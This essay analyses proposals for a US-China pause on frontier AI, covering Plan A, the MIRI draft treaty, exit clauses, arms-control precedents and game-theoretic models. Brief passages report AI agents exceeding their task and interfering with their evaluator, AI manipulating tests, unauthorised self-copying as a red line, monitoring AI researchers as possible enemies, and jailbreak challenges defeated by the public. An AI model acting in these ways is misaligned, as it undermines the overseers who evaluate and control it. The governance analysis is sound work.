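The AI Futures Project would put the stop near the beginning. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of its Plan A on 9 July, explaining that its authors think people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, as the AI Futures Project says in its announcement. With a deal, it arrives in 2040, after five steps:

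1. In 2029, countries declare their compute and stop all new training for about six months.
2. The United States and China negotiate joint rules.
3. Training resumes in data centres that both countries can audit, with nearly all research public. From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at the level of top human experts and put AI systems to work on alignment.
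5. Around 2040 they allow superintelligence, provided researchers are by then very confident that they can align it.

The stop can come first because it is relatively easy to check. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the project's supplements, inspectors could enforce it with declarations and physical visits, without seeing any code. Resuming is much harder because it requires monitoring equipment. The equipment that Astral Codex Ten describes would take one or two years, so if the stop lasts only six months, engineers would have to start work on it six to eighteen months before the deal.

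It also relies on two governments being alarmed enough to halt a huge industry before they know the final terms. The AI Futures Project assumes this of the United States, which makes only good choices in the scenario while other countries pursue their own interests. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project's members put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now favours a different first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. That may be true for a while, but the follower in Gan's model catches up in about a year, so China would have to accept within about that time.

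If the talks failed during the first stop, each government would at least know more about the other's chips. They could extend the halt with crude inspections or go back to racing. A failure in the late 2030s would be more dangerous because of all the compute built in the meantime. In Forethought, Davidson compared this danger to dry tinder.

### Why resume at all?

The AI Futures Project calls a long or indefinite halt Plan S, and the MIRI draft is the most detailed version of it. The first argument for resuming is that AIs may be needed to do the alignment research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone to solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers with human ability, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve it in a few years if people could build them.

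Using aligned AI to work out how to align AI is circular. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the plan deals with this by treating the AIs doing the research as possible enemies. They would work in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander thinks this could contain AI at the level of top human experts, but not a superintelligence.

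He also gives four reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. First, agreements break down. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the arrangement had been suspended by 2023 and expired in 2026. Second, a covert project with hidden chips might succeed if it had more than ten years. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, no inspector could find every machine that matters. Fourth, waiting would leave people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

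Defenders of a halt can point first to the risk of building those AI researchers. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the world adopts Plan A. He accepts that risk because he considers every alternative worse, but supporters of Plan S dispute this.

A halt is also simpler to run because nobody has to judge whether new frontier models are safe if none are being trained. *AI 2040 transparency plan* lists this as a difference between a shutdown and the other options. Under Plan A, regulators would have to make these judgements correctly for years, with companies and ministries eager for them to find the models safe.

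A halt also doesn't have to be permanent. The last two stages in Scher and colleagues' appendix are to prepare for superintelligence and then build it. That weakens Alexander's worry about pandemics and nuclear war, since AI could still eventually help with both. It does less to answer his worries about covert projects and better chips. For those, the MIRI draft relies on its controls over research and hardware.

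Some supporters of a halt want research controls that go much further than Plan A's. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that someone will publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and would make it a crime to spread such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials shared such an algorithm in secret, each government could run it without the other knowing. So although secrecy might keep the algorithm from terrorists, it would do little to keep the two governments to the deal.

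People also disagree about how to use a few extra decades. A second commenter wants to use them to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo thinks a large increase across the whole population is very unlikely even within sixty years, and notes that smarter people might also build superintelligence faster. He expects other changes to help, such as better public reasoning and a norm that developers must prove their systems safe.

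A participant in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a discussion from September 2026, argued that the political momentum of recent weeks favoured Plan S and that campaigners should use it. Another replied that a deal against all AI progress can't last for millennia, and that the race after its collapse might be harder because China would be stronger. Few supporters of a halt need it to last that long, but even a thirty-year halt would have to survive many changes of government in Washington.

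In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A". Both plans begin in nearly the same way, by counting chips and stopping new training, so governments could agree on those steps before settling what comes next. They would have to choose soon afterwards, because Plan A involves building many more data centres and supporters of a halt would want fewer.

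### Who decides what is allowed?

When training resumes under Plan A, American and Chinese regulators have to agree on how capable AI may become and when, which algorithms to ban, and which lines of research help safety enough to justify the capability they add. In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AI learn on the job. The method would be worth a lot of money, but a model that keeps learning can change after its pre-release safety tests. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

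*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* uses this example to argue that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. The essay's author also objects that the scenario's international consortium keeps making wise decisions, though nothing in its design explains why it would. A co-author of the plan replied that it would improve on the present, but the critic thinks the missing procedure could keep governments from signing at all. An official would be trading a vague risk of AI takeover for the definite risk that a rival could cripple the country's economy, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain from a crisis in which both sides lost their chips.

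The project replied more fully to another critic, the policy specialist Séb Krier, who objected to elites deciding which research is permissible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices and otherwise let companies choose their own approach. The evidence would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work.

This narrows what governments have to agree on, but the 2031 example is far from the floor. In that example, two sets of regulators reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Openness helps when people disagree about the facts, but these regulators disagree about how much danger a large profit justifies. Krier also doubted that Chinese regulators would explain their decisions in public. The response repeats why China would want a deal, which doesn't address his doubt.

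The METR researcher who writes for Planned Obsolescence makes a better case for openness. Rival companies could object as soon as someone broke the spirit of a rule, so governments would not need to spell out every case in advance. Kokotajlo similarly imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, like the staffs of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation broke down soon after they won.

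A default rule might fill part of the gap by, for example, letting either government suspend a disputed method for six months while both tested it. The time limit would keep each government from blocking the other's discoveries indefinitely. They would still have to decide what to do when the six months ended, but they would have test results by then and would not be arguing in an immediate crisis.

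### Brake when a warning sign appears

The last sequence, which Wagman (2026) suggests in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would have the two governments agree on when to slow or pause AI development, but not on how fast it should go. Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, lists possible warning signs, including rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, increasingly clever attempts by AI to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in compute, and practices that make it harder for people to see what AI is doing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work before the capability arrived.

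The idea has a precedent in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which proposes red lines, such as AI that copies itself without permission, and early-warning thresholds some way below them. Governments already have some rules to build on. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, that New York requires reports within about 72 hours, and that China also demands rapid reports of serious incidents. But these rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and Wagman wants earlier action.

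This sequence is fairly easy to begin because neither country has to give anything up on the day it signs. The difficulty comes later, in judging whether a warning sign has appeared. One such sign is growth in AI's contribution to research. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so if governments had agreed to pause at 1.5, the highest estimate would have required a pause and the lowest would not. The company that would have to stop also holds most of the evidence. Sudden attempts by AI systems to manipulate tests are an even less reliable sign, since testers see only the attempts they catch.

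Governments would also have to set the trigger well below the level they feared. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, by whatever measure they use. If they need three months to run tests, argue about the results and stop the work, the ability will by then be 1.7 times the trigger level. If they need six months, it will be 2.8 times.

Some of Wagman's signs may already be visible. She cites an incident in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If so, negotiators would have to either set the triggers above present levels, which implies that present levels are acceptable, or start braking as soon as they signed, which amounts to a pause.

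Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and bad enough for the cheater that both sides prefer to comply. Inspectors can't set up such a verification system in the week after an alarm, so the tools would have to exist beforehand. Without them, both sides would promise to stop when a pause was triggered, but there would be no way to check whether either had.

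Triggers may work best as part of another sequence. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't say when anyone should use the tools it asks for, and Scher and colleagues don't say when each of their stages should begin. Governments could agree, for example, to halt large training runs once a threefold speed-up in AI research was confirmed, even if the treaty was unfinished. They would need to have prepared a simple way to stop the runs, counted the chips and trained inspectors beforehand.

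## How would a pause end?

Governments that agree in advance on what starts a pause also need to agree on what ends it. A pause can expire on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has made AI safer by then. The parties can also renew it, perhaps many times, or replace it with permanent rules, which may be looser or stricter than the pause.

Replacing an interim arrangement can take decades. In 1948 governments began to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally, until they could set up an International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organization, and the provisional agreement lasted 47 years, until the World Trade Organization absorbed its rules in 1995. Trading countries tolerated the delay because the provisional rules worked well enough, but a crude freeze on AI training would be much harder to tolerate for that long.

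An essay from September 2026, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, describes a freeze of this kind. A US president alarmed about superintelligence would have two to four weeks to arrange the freeze, which would give negotiators about three months to reach a durable deal. According to the essay, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. If a durable deal took as long, the parties would have to renew the three-month freeze nineteen times. The essay raises two questions it doesn't answer: who would sign off on resuming, and how to keep that decision from people who gain by resuming or by never resuming.

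### Seven ways to end a limit

In July 2026, Finke tried to work out how a pause would end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft, and that a few outsiders can still do some frontier work. Finke also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. When the parties meet a condition for relaxing the limit, they raise it one step.

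Past treaties offer few models for ending a pause. Finke surveyed the exit clauses of arms control and environmental agreements and found none that defines when the treaty has achieved its purpose. The clauses mostly deal with countries that want to leave before then.

Finke therefore proposes four criteria for the conditions that would end a pause. A condition is accurate if the parties can meet it only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies push to meet it and opponents push to block it. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether they have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind has a lawful way out. It has precedent if something similar has worked before. Finke thinks governments that feared AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s would care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

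| What would loosen or end the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the text, so all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date, with a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| One country's withdrawal, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness, such as alignment research and defences against misuse | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
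| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

A crude way to combine these grades is to count low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, and to give the criteria weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Preparedness then scores 23 out of 30 and an absence of incidents scores 21, while the other graded conditions score between 17 and 19. The high score for an absence of incidents is odd, since Finke writes that a period without incidents under the limit is far from clear evidence that development without the limit would be safe. If Finke had graded this condition's accuracy low rather than medium, it would score 17.

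That makes preparedness by far the strongest condition for ending a pause, but nobody has yet written a version that governments could sign. Finke sketches several but recommends none.

### Five years, with an exit at four months

The study recommends leaving the hard question of when to relax the limits until after the agreement takes effect. The agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but here the limits would apply from the first day and only the conditions for relaxing them would come later.

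A fixed compute limit would become less effective over five years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run at the limit would by then achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today, and about 2,200 times as much after the extension. Finke accepts that a compute limit slows AI rather than stopping it. But the technology would keep changing while the new organization wrote conditions for it, so the organization would need the power to propose a lower limit as well as a higher one.

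A country could also leave at any time on four months' notice, if it cited extraordinary events. Finke wants signatories to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The fastest gigawatt-scale site now planned will take 12 months.

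This leaves no room for delay. If the signatories noticed the construction after two months and argued for another month before giving notice, they could start training in month seven. A builder who matched the record would have finished three months earlier, although one who took a year would still need five more months. The signatories would also have better models and more researchers, so they might keep their lead even if they started late.

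The scenario may be unlikely. A gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100 chips, which is slightly more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could hold back countries that refused to join. Finke would recommend no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. So if the MIRI team is right, Finke's reasoning supports leaving out a withdrawal clause rather than including one that allows a quick exit.

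Few governments would sign on those terms. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes earlier research suggesting that exit clauses encourage countries to join by insuring them against other members leaving or circumstances changing. A long notice period also protects the remaining members from sudden opportunism. Four months' notice is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites for comparison.

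A longer withdrawal period can shorten a country's absence from an agreement, as it did with the Paris climate agreement. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's rules delayed its departure until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. His successor rejoined, and the country was outside for only 107 days. With a four-month clause, it could have left by October 2017. A similar delay would matter more in an AI agreement, because a country that had resumed frontier training for three years could not undo the effects by rejoining.

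### No end date in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but might not be enough.

A country may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a phrase borrowed from older arms treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help the other parties ensure that it can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them.

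Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the historical withdrawal terms they could readily find. They want leaving to be lawful but useless to a country that plans to race, since one departure could lead to others. Under Finke's terms, by contrast, a departing country would keep everything it had.

The surrender clause could probably restrain a country that depends on imported chips, but the United States and China seem much less likely to obey it. The council that must approve where the chips go would consist of the departing country and its main rival. A government determined to race would more likely keep its data centres and dare the other to act. The clause might also deter governments that sincerely want a halt, because a legislature would have to accept that changing its mind later would mean losing the country's chip industry. One of the drafters has admitted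 having little confidence in these particular terms.

Some supporters of Plan A complain that the MIRI draft has no exit plan. They argue in part that the draft would slow the alignment research on which any safe exit depends, because researchers couldn't study stronger models. Defenders of the draft answer that the council can loosen the rules once researchers bring it convincing safety cases (structured arguments that a given system is safe). They say people will know far more by then, so detailed conditions written now would be guesses. The critics respond that once the council starts approving frontier development, the world is more or less back in Plan A.

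In the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that before lifting the halt, leaders might require years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a global project that proceeds cautiously. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power. The draft has no way to settle a disagreement about whether these conditions hold. If American leaders thought AI was safe and Chinese leaders didn't, the halt would continue until one side gave in or left the agreement. Scher and colleagues also foresee a less orderly end, in which leaders fear a covert project so much that they consider cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

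### What exit clauses did in past arms treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was due to run until the end of 1936 and to continue after that, but any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan did so in December 1934. Talks on new limits failed to keep Japan in, and by the end of 1937 Britain, the United States and Japan had all begun building new battleships. The notice period delayed construction, but countries could still prepare for it. Japanese designers had started planning the battleship *Yamato* in 1934. A country that gave notice under an AI agreement could likewise spend the notice period buying chips and planning its first training run.

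The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but a party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. No other government had to agree that these threats were extraordinary events. The withdrawal took effect the following June, leaving the United States free to build its missile defences. A day later, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads.

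To withdraw from the NPT, a country must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had only one day of notice left. Many governments never accepted this, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agreement should at least say that a country which cancels its withdrawal has to start the notice period again.

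The NPT also had an unusual rule that required its members to choose, after 25 years, between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. They could not let it lapse. In 1995 some countries without nuclear weapons wanted fixed periods, so that they could press the nuclear powers to disarm at each renewal. They accepted an indefinite extension in return for promises, including a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Negotiators finished the ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the countries that want it can no longer threaten to withhold a renewal.

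Two later treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had fixed terms. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) expired in December 2009, 14 months before its successor, New START, took effect. Inspections stopped in the meantime. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed on the extension in early 2021, days before the deadline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which the treaty did not provide for, but kept to the limits on its forces, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*.

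In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. The United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", reports Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. American officials also wanted to address China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join talks. Six months after the treaty expired there was still no dialogue on a replacement, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", reports DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

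The end of New START did not immediately set off a build-up. Liang quotes the Russian foreign minister promising, a week after the expiry, to respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Such restraint would be less likely after an AI pause lapsed, because a lead of a few months in AI could matter a great deal, while a few hundred extra warheads add little to arsenals that can already destroy the other side.

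### Who gains if the talks fail?

New START also shows how much depends on the default, meaning what happens if nobody agrees. Russia wanted to keep the limits for a while, and the United States was content to let them expire. Because the treaty ended by default, the United States didn't have to do anything to get its way.

Suppose two countries have paused AI development and are negotiating permanent rules. One is keen to resume and the other is cautious. Permanent rules would be worth 12 points to them in total, which they divide by making the rules looser or stricter. Neither will accept less than it would get if the talks failed, and they split the rest equally.

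| If the talks fail | Value of failure (keen, cautious) | Left to share | Value of a deal (keen, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause lapses | 6, 2 | 4 | 8, 4 |
| The pause continues | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 8 |
| The pause continues, but the keen country can leave easily | 5, 2 | 5 | 7.5, 4.5 |
| The pause lapses, and the keen country fears a race too | 3, 2 | 7 | 6.5, 5.5 |
| The limit rises by a small agreed step | 4, 4 | 4 | 6, 6 |

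In the first two rows, changing only the default moves four points from one country to the other. Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it, so a government that wanted to resume could reject every set of conditions the new organization proposed and wait for the agreement to expire. Under the MIRI draft, the halt continues by default. Each country can keep it in place by withholding consent, as opponents of whaling have done for four decades under a rule that requires a three-quarters majority to change catch limits.

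The third row shows why the exit clause matters as much as the end date. If the keen country can leave easily, a pause that continues by default gives the cautious country hardly any leverage, because the other side can withdraw when the talks fail. This may be the best argument for MIRI's harsh withdrawal terms, since without them unlimited duration would bind countries much less than it appears to.

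In the fourth row, the keen country gains less from a lapse because it also fears what would follow. It might hide that fear to bargain harder, and if the other side called its bluff, both could end up in a race neither wanted. A limit that rose slightly each year would divide the leverage more evenly, but it would also let AI become more powerful just because diplomats had failed to agree.

### Who could say that AI is safe enough?

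Whichever default governments choose, somebody has to judge whether the parties have met the conditions for relaxing the limit. Developers understand their systems best but would profit from relaxing it, and a government that was behind in AI might want the pause to continue until it had caught up. The table shows how each side could exploit the main tests.

| Test | How someone eager to resume could pass it | How someone eager to keep the pause could block it |
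|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Stockpile chips and lobby before the vote | Lobby for another extension |
| An expert council's approval | Appoint or fund sympathetic experts | Appoint experts who will never be satisfied |
| Solutions to set research problems | Get the problems defined narrowly | Add new problems as researchers solve the old ones |
| Resistance to attack | Hire weak attackers and allow them little time | Demand that no attack ever succeeds |
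| An absence of incidents | Fail to report incidents, or blame the user | Cause an incident on purpose |
| A global project | Found one in name only | Refuse to join it |
| National plans for advanced AI | Submit empty plans | Submit nothing |

Finke considers having an expert council estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the limit. Governments might reject its answer because they were more or less cautious than the experts, or because they worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI. They could overrule the council, as the whaling commission's majority overruled its scientists, unless they had agreed beforehand to be bound by its verdict. Some governments might not sign an agreement that bound them in this way.

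A council could answer narrower questions more reliably. Finke suggests a list of research problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. One candidate is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned and prove that it meets a written safety requirement. A valid proof is hard to fake, but it shows only that the system meets the requirement, and a company could meet a badly written one with a dangerous system. The company could also supply proofs about a model too weak to be useful. Finke would therefore ask for proofs about systems that could deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

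Tests of resistance to attack are more practical, but their results can depend heavily on who does the testing. In one of Finke's examples, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. Many got some harmful answers, but none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people defeated it completely within five days. A regulator who had seen only the first result might have raised the limit.

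Incident counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If ending a pause required a low count, one saboteur could prolong it. Requiring a plan from every government would let any one of them do the same. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

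Scher and colleagues have in mind years of successful alignment research, which would be harder to fake than any single test. But under their limit, researchers could do this research only on existing models and weaker new ones, so someone would eventually have to approve the first stronger model without a record for anything like it. Raising the limit a little at a time, as Finke envisages, would make that approval less risky, provided the parties study each new generation of models before they allow the next and can still lower the limit if they find problems.

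## Why would states agree or refuse?

Each government would weigh what it could gain by pausing advanced AI development against what it could gain by continuing, and its decision would depend partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### A game of mutual restraint

Suppose only the United States and China matter, and each must choose to pause frontier development or race without knowing the other's choice. Advanced AI is worth 12 points to the two countries together. If both pause, they get 6 each. A country that races while the other pauses gets 10 and leaves its rival with 2. If both race, they get 5 each, because each wastes a point on the contest. Any race might also end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The numbers are invented to help show what changes when governments worry more about catastrophe.

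If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the average results are as follows, with the American score first:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 6, 6 | 1.8, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 1.8 | 4.5, 4.5 |

If China pauses, the United States does better by racing (9 points rather than 6). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (4.5 rather than 1.8). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4.5, though each would get 6 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep its word.

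With a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the results change:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Now a country that races against a pausing rival gets 5 points instead of 6, so neither wants to cheat while the other pauses. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing too. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them may leave to chase a hare. Both countries prefer to pause, but only if each is confident enough that the other will too.

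With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe passes 40 percent. Above that level, greater fear of a race means that each side needs less confidence in the other:

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | How sure each side must be that the other will pause |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 45% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 38% |
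| 80% | 13% |

In a stag hunt, inspections can give each country enough confidence that the other will pause too, but in a prisoner's dilemma they have to do more, because each country wants to cheat even when it trusts the other. As in Gan's model, a pause can still hold if each side is likely enough to catch cheating in time to respond. At a 10 percent risk, the chance of catching it in time must be at least two in three.

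### Which beliefs matter

Which game governments think they are playing depends partly on how much they believe the winner would gain, as well as on the overall level of risk they see. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). If a lone winner takes all 12 points, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 50 percent, rather than 40, before either side would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone.

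Whether a government prefers to race or pause can depend on how much danger it thinks a second racer adds. Suppose two racers are twice as dangerous as one, because a country with no rival can be more careful. If one racer means a 25 percent risk and two mean 50 percent, racing alone is worth 7.5 points and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's argument that the United States should keep its lead and use it to slow down safely is close to this case. But if one racer means a 45 percent risk and two mean 90 percent, each country does best to pause whatever the other does. Someone who is nearly certain that a race would be fatal can therefore believe that stopping alone is in the national interest.

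The two governments also need to hold similar beliefs about the risk. If Washington puts it at 10 percent and Beijing at 50, Washington will race, and Beijing, knowing this, will race as well. Neither can be sure what the other believes, and a government that privately dismissed the danger could still make alarmed speeches, hoping its rival would slow down.

Beliefs can change quickly, though. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. A newspaper report the following month, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), described officials in both countries as alarmed enough to explore an emergency channel, an idea the Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in. The episode is good evidence that a striking model can get governments to talk, but much weaker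 evidence that it could get them to stop development, since an emergency channel doesn't require either country to slow down.

Friedman criticizes Plan A for assuming that Chinese leaders will want a deal once they understand superintelligence. He argues that they might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international scheme that exposed their research and reduced the Communist Party's power.

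### Who keeps the lead?

The game treats the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. If both stop training, it keeps its lead. If they keep working but share their research, as in Plan A, China catches up. Friedman points out that access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to close the gap would attract Beijing but deter Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment".

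In principle, the two sides could still find a division that suits both, because a race risks destroying so much. At a 50 percent risk, a race leaves an average of 5 points for the two countries to share, while a pause leaves 12. But both may be overconfident about how well they would do in a race, which makes a deal harder to reach. Suppose the United States thinks it would win 9 of the 10 points and China thinks it would win 6. At a 10 percent risk, they would demand at least 8.1 and 5.4 points from a deal, or 13.5 in total, which is more than the 12 available. Their combined demands fall as the risk rises, to exactly 12 points at 20 percent and 7.5 at 50 percent, which leaves 4.5 points to bargain over.

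Published estimates of the American lead give both sides reason for optimism. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind their American rivals in performance, the smallest gap on record. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that a Mozilla study put China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) said the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

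Four to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026. The 3 percent figure doesn't contradict it, because a few points on a test that the best models have nearly mastered can take months to gain. But all of these figures apply to a race at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that negotiators should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from its own chips, talent and data, and a part that it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. The larger the second part, the stronger Kokotajlo's argument that an American slowdown would slow China too.

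American negotiators would want a freeze to cover distillation and smuggling as well as training, because otherwise China could keep catching up with existing models. Beijing has already rejected similar measures. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of sanctions on Chinese AI companies in a dispute over distillation, China's commerce ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

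Access to chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer China. Friedman includes conditional relief from export controls among the steps worth trying. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States should not even contemplate such a trade. Many members of Congress want tighter controls. Inspectors would also have to make sure that China didn't train new models on the chips.

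Each side would also consider who would be ahead if the deal broke down. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At those odds, an American official would see sharing research as helping a future opponent, and a Chinese official would see a freeze as years without a chance to catch up.

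### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts and China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this mismatch to the governments' different aims. China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States saw it as a matter of national security.

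In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the rule sensible anyway, so in game-theoretic terms restraint was the better choice whatever the rival did. A pause on frontier AI is much harder to agree on because few people in either government think their country should pause whatever the other does.

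After that, the official dialogue lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to restart it. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), the delegations had their first meeting shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

The state visit produced the only official texts so far. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council published nearly the same text the next day, but wrote "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both and explains that the wording differs because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed it. "SI" in the White House text therefore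 means AI in general, not specifically AI that surpasses human experts.

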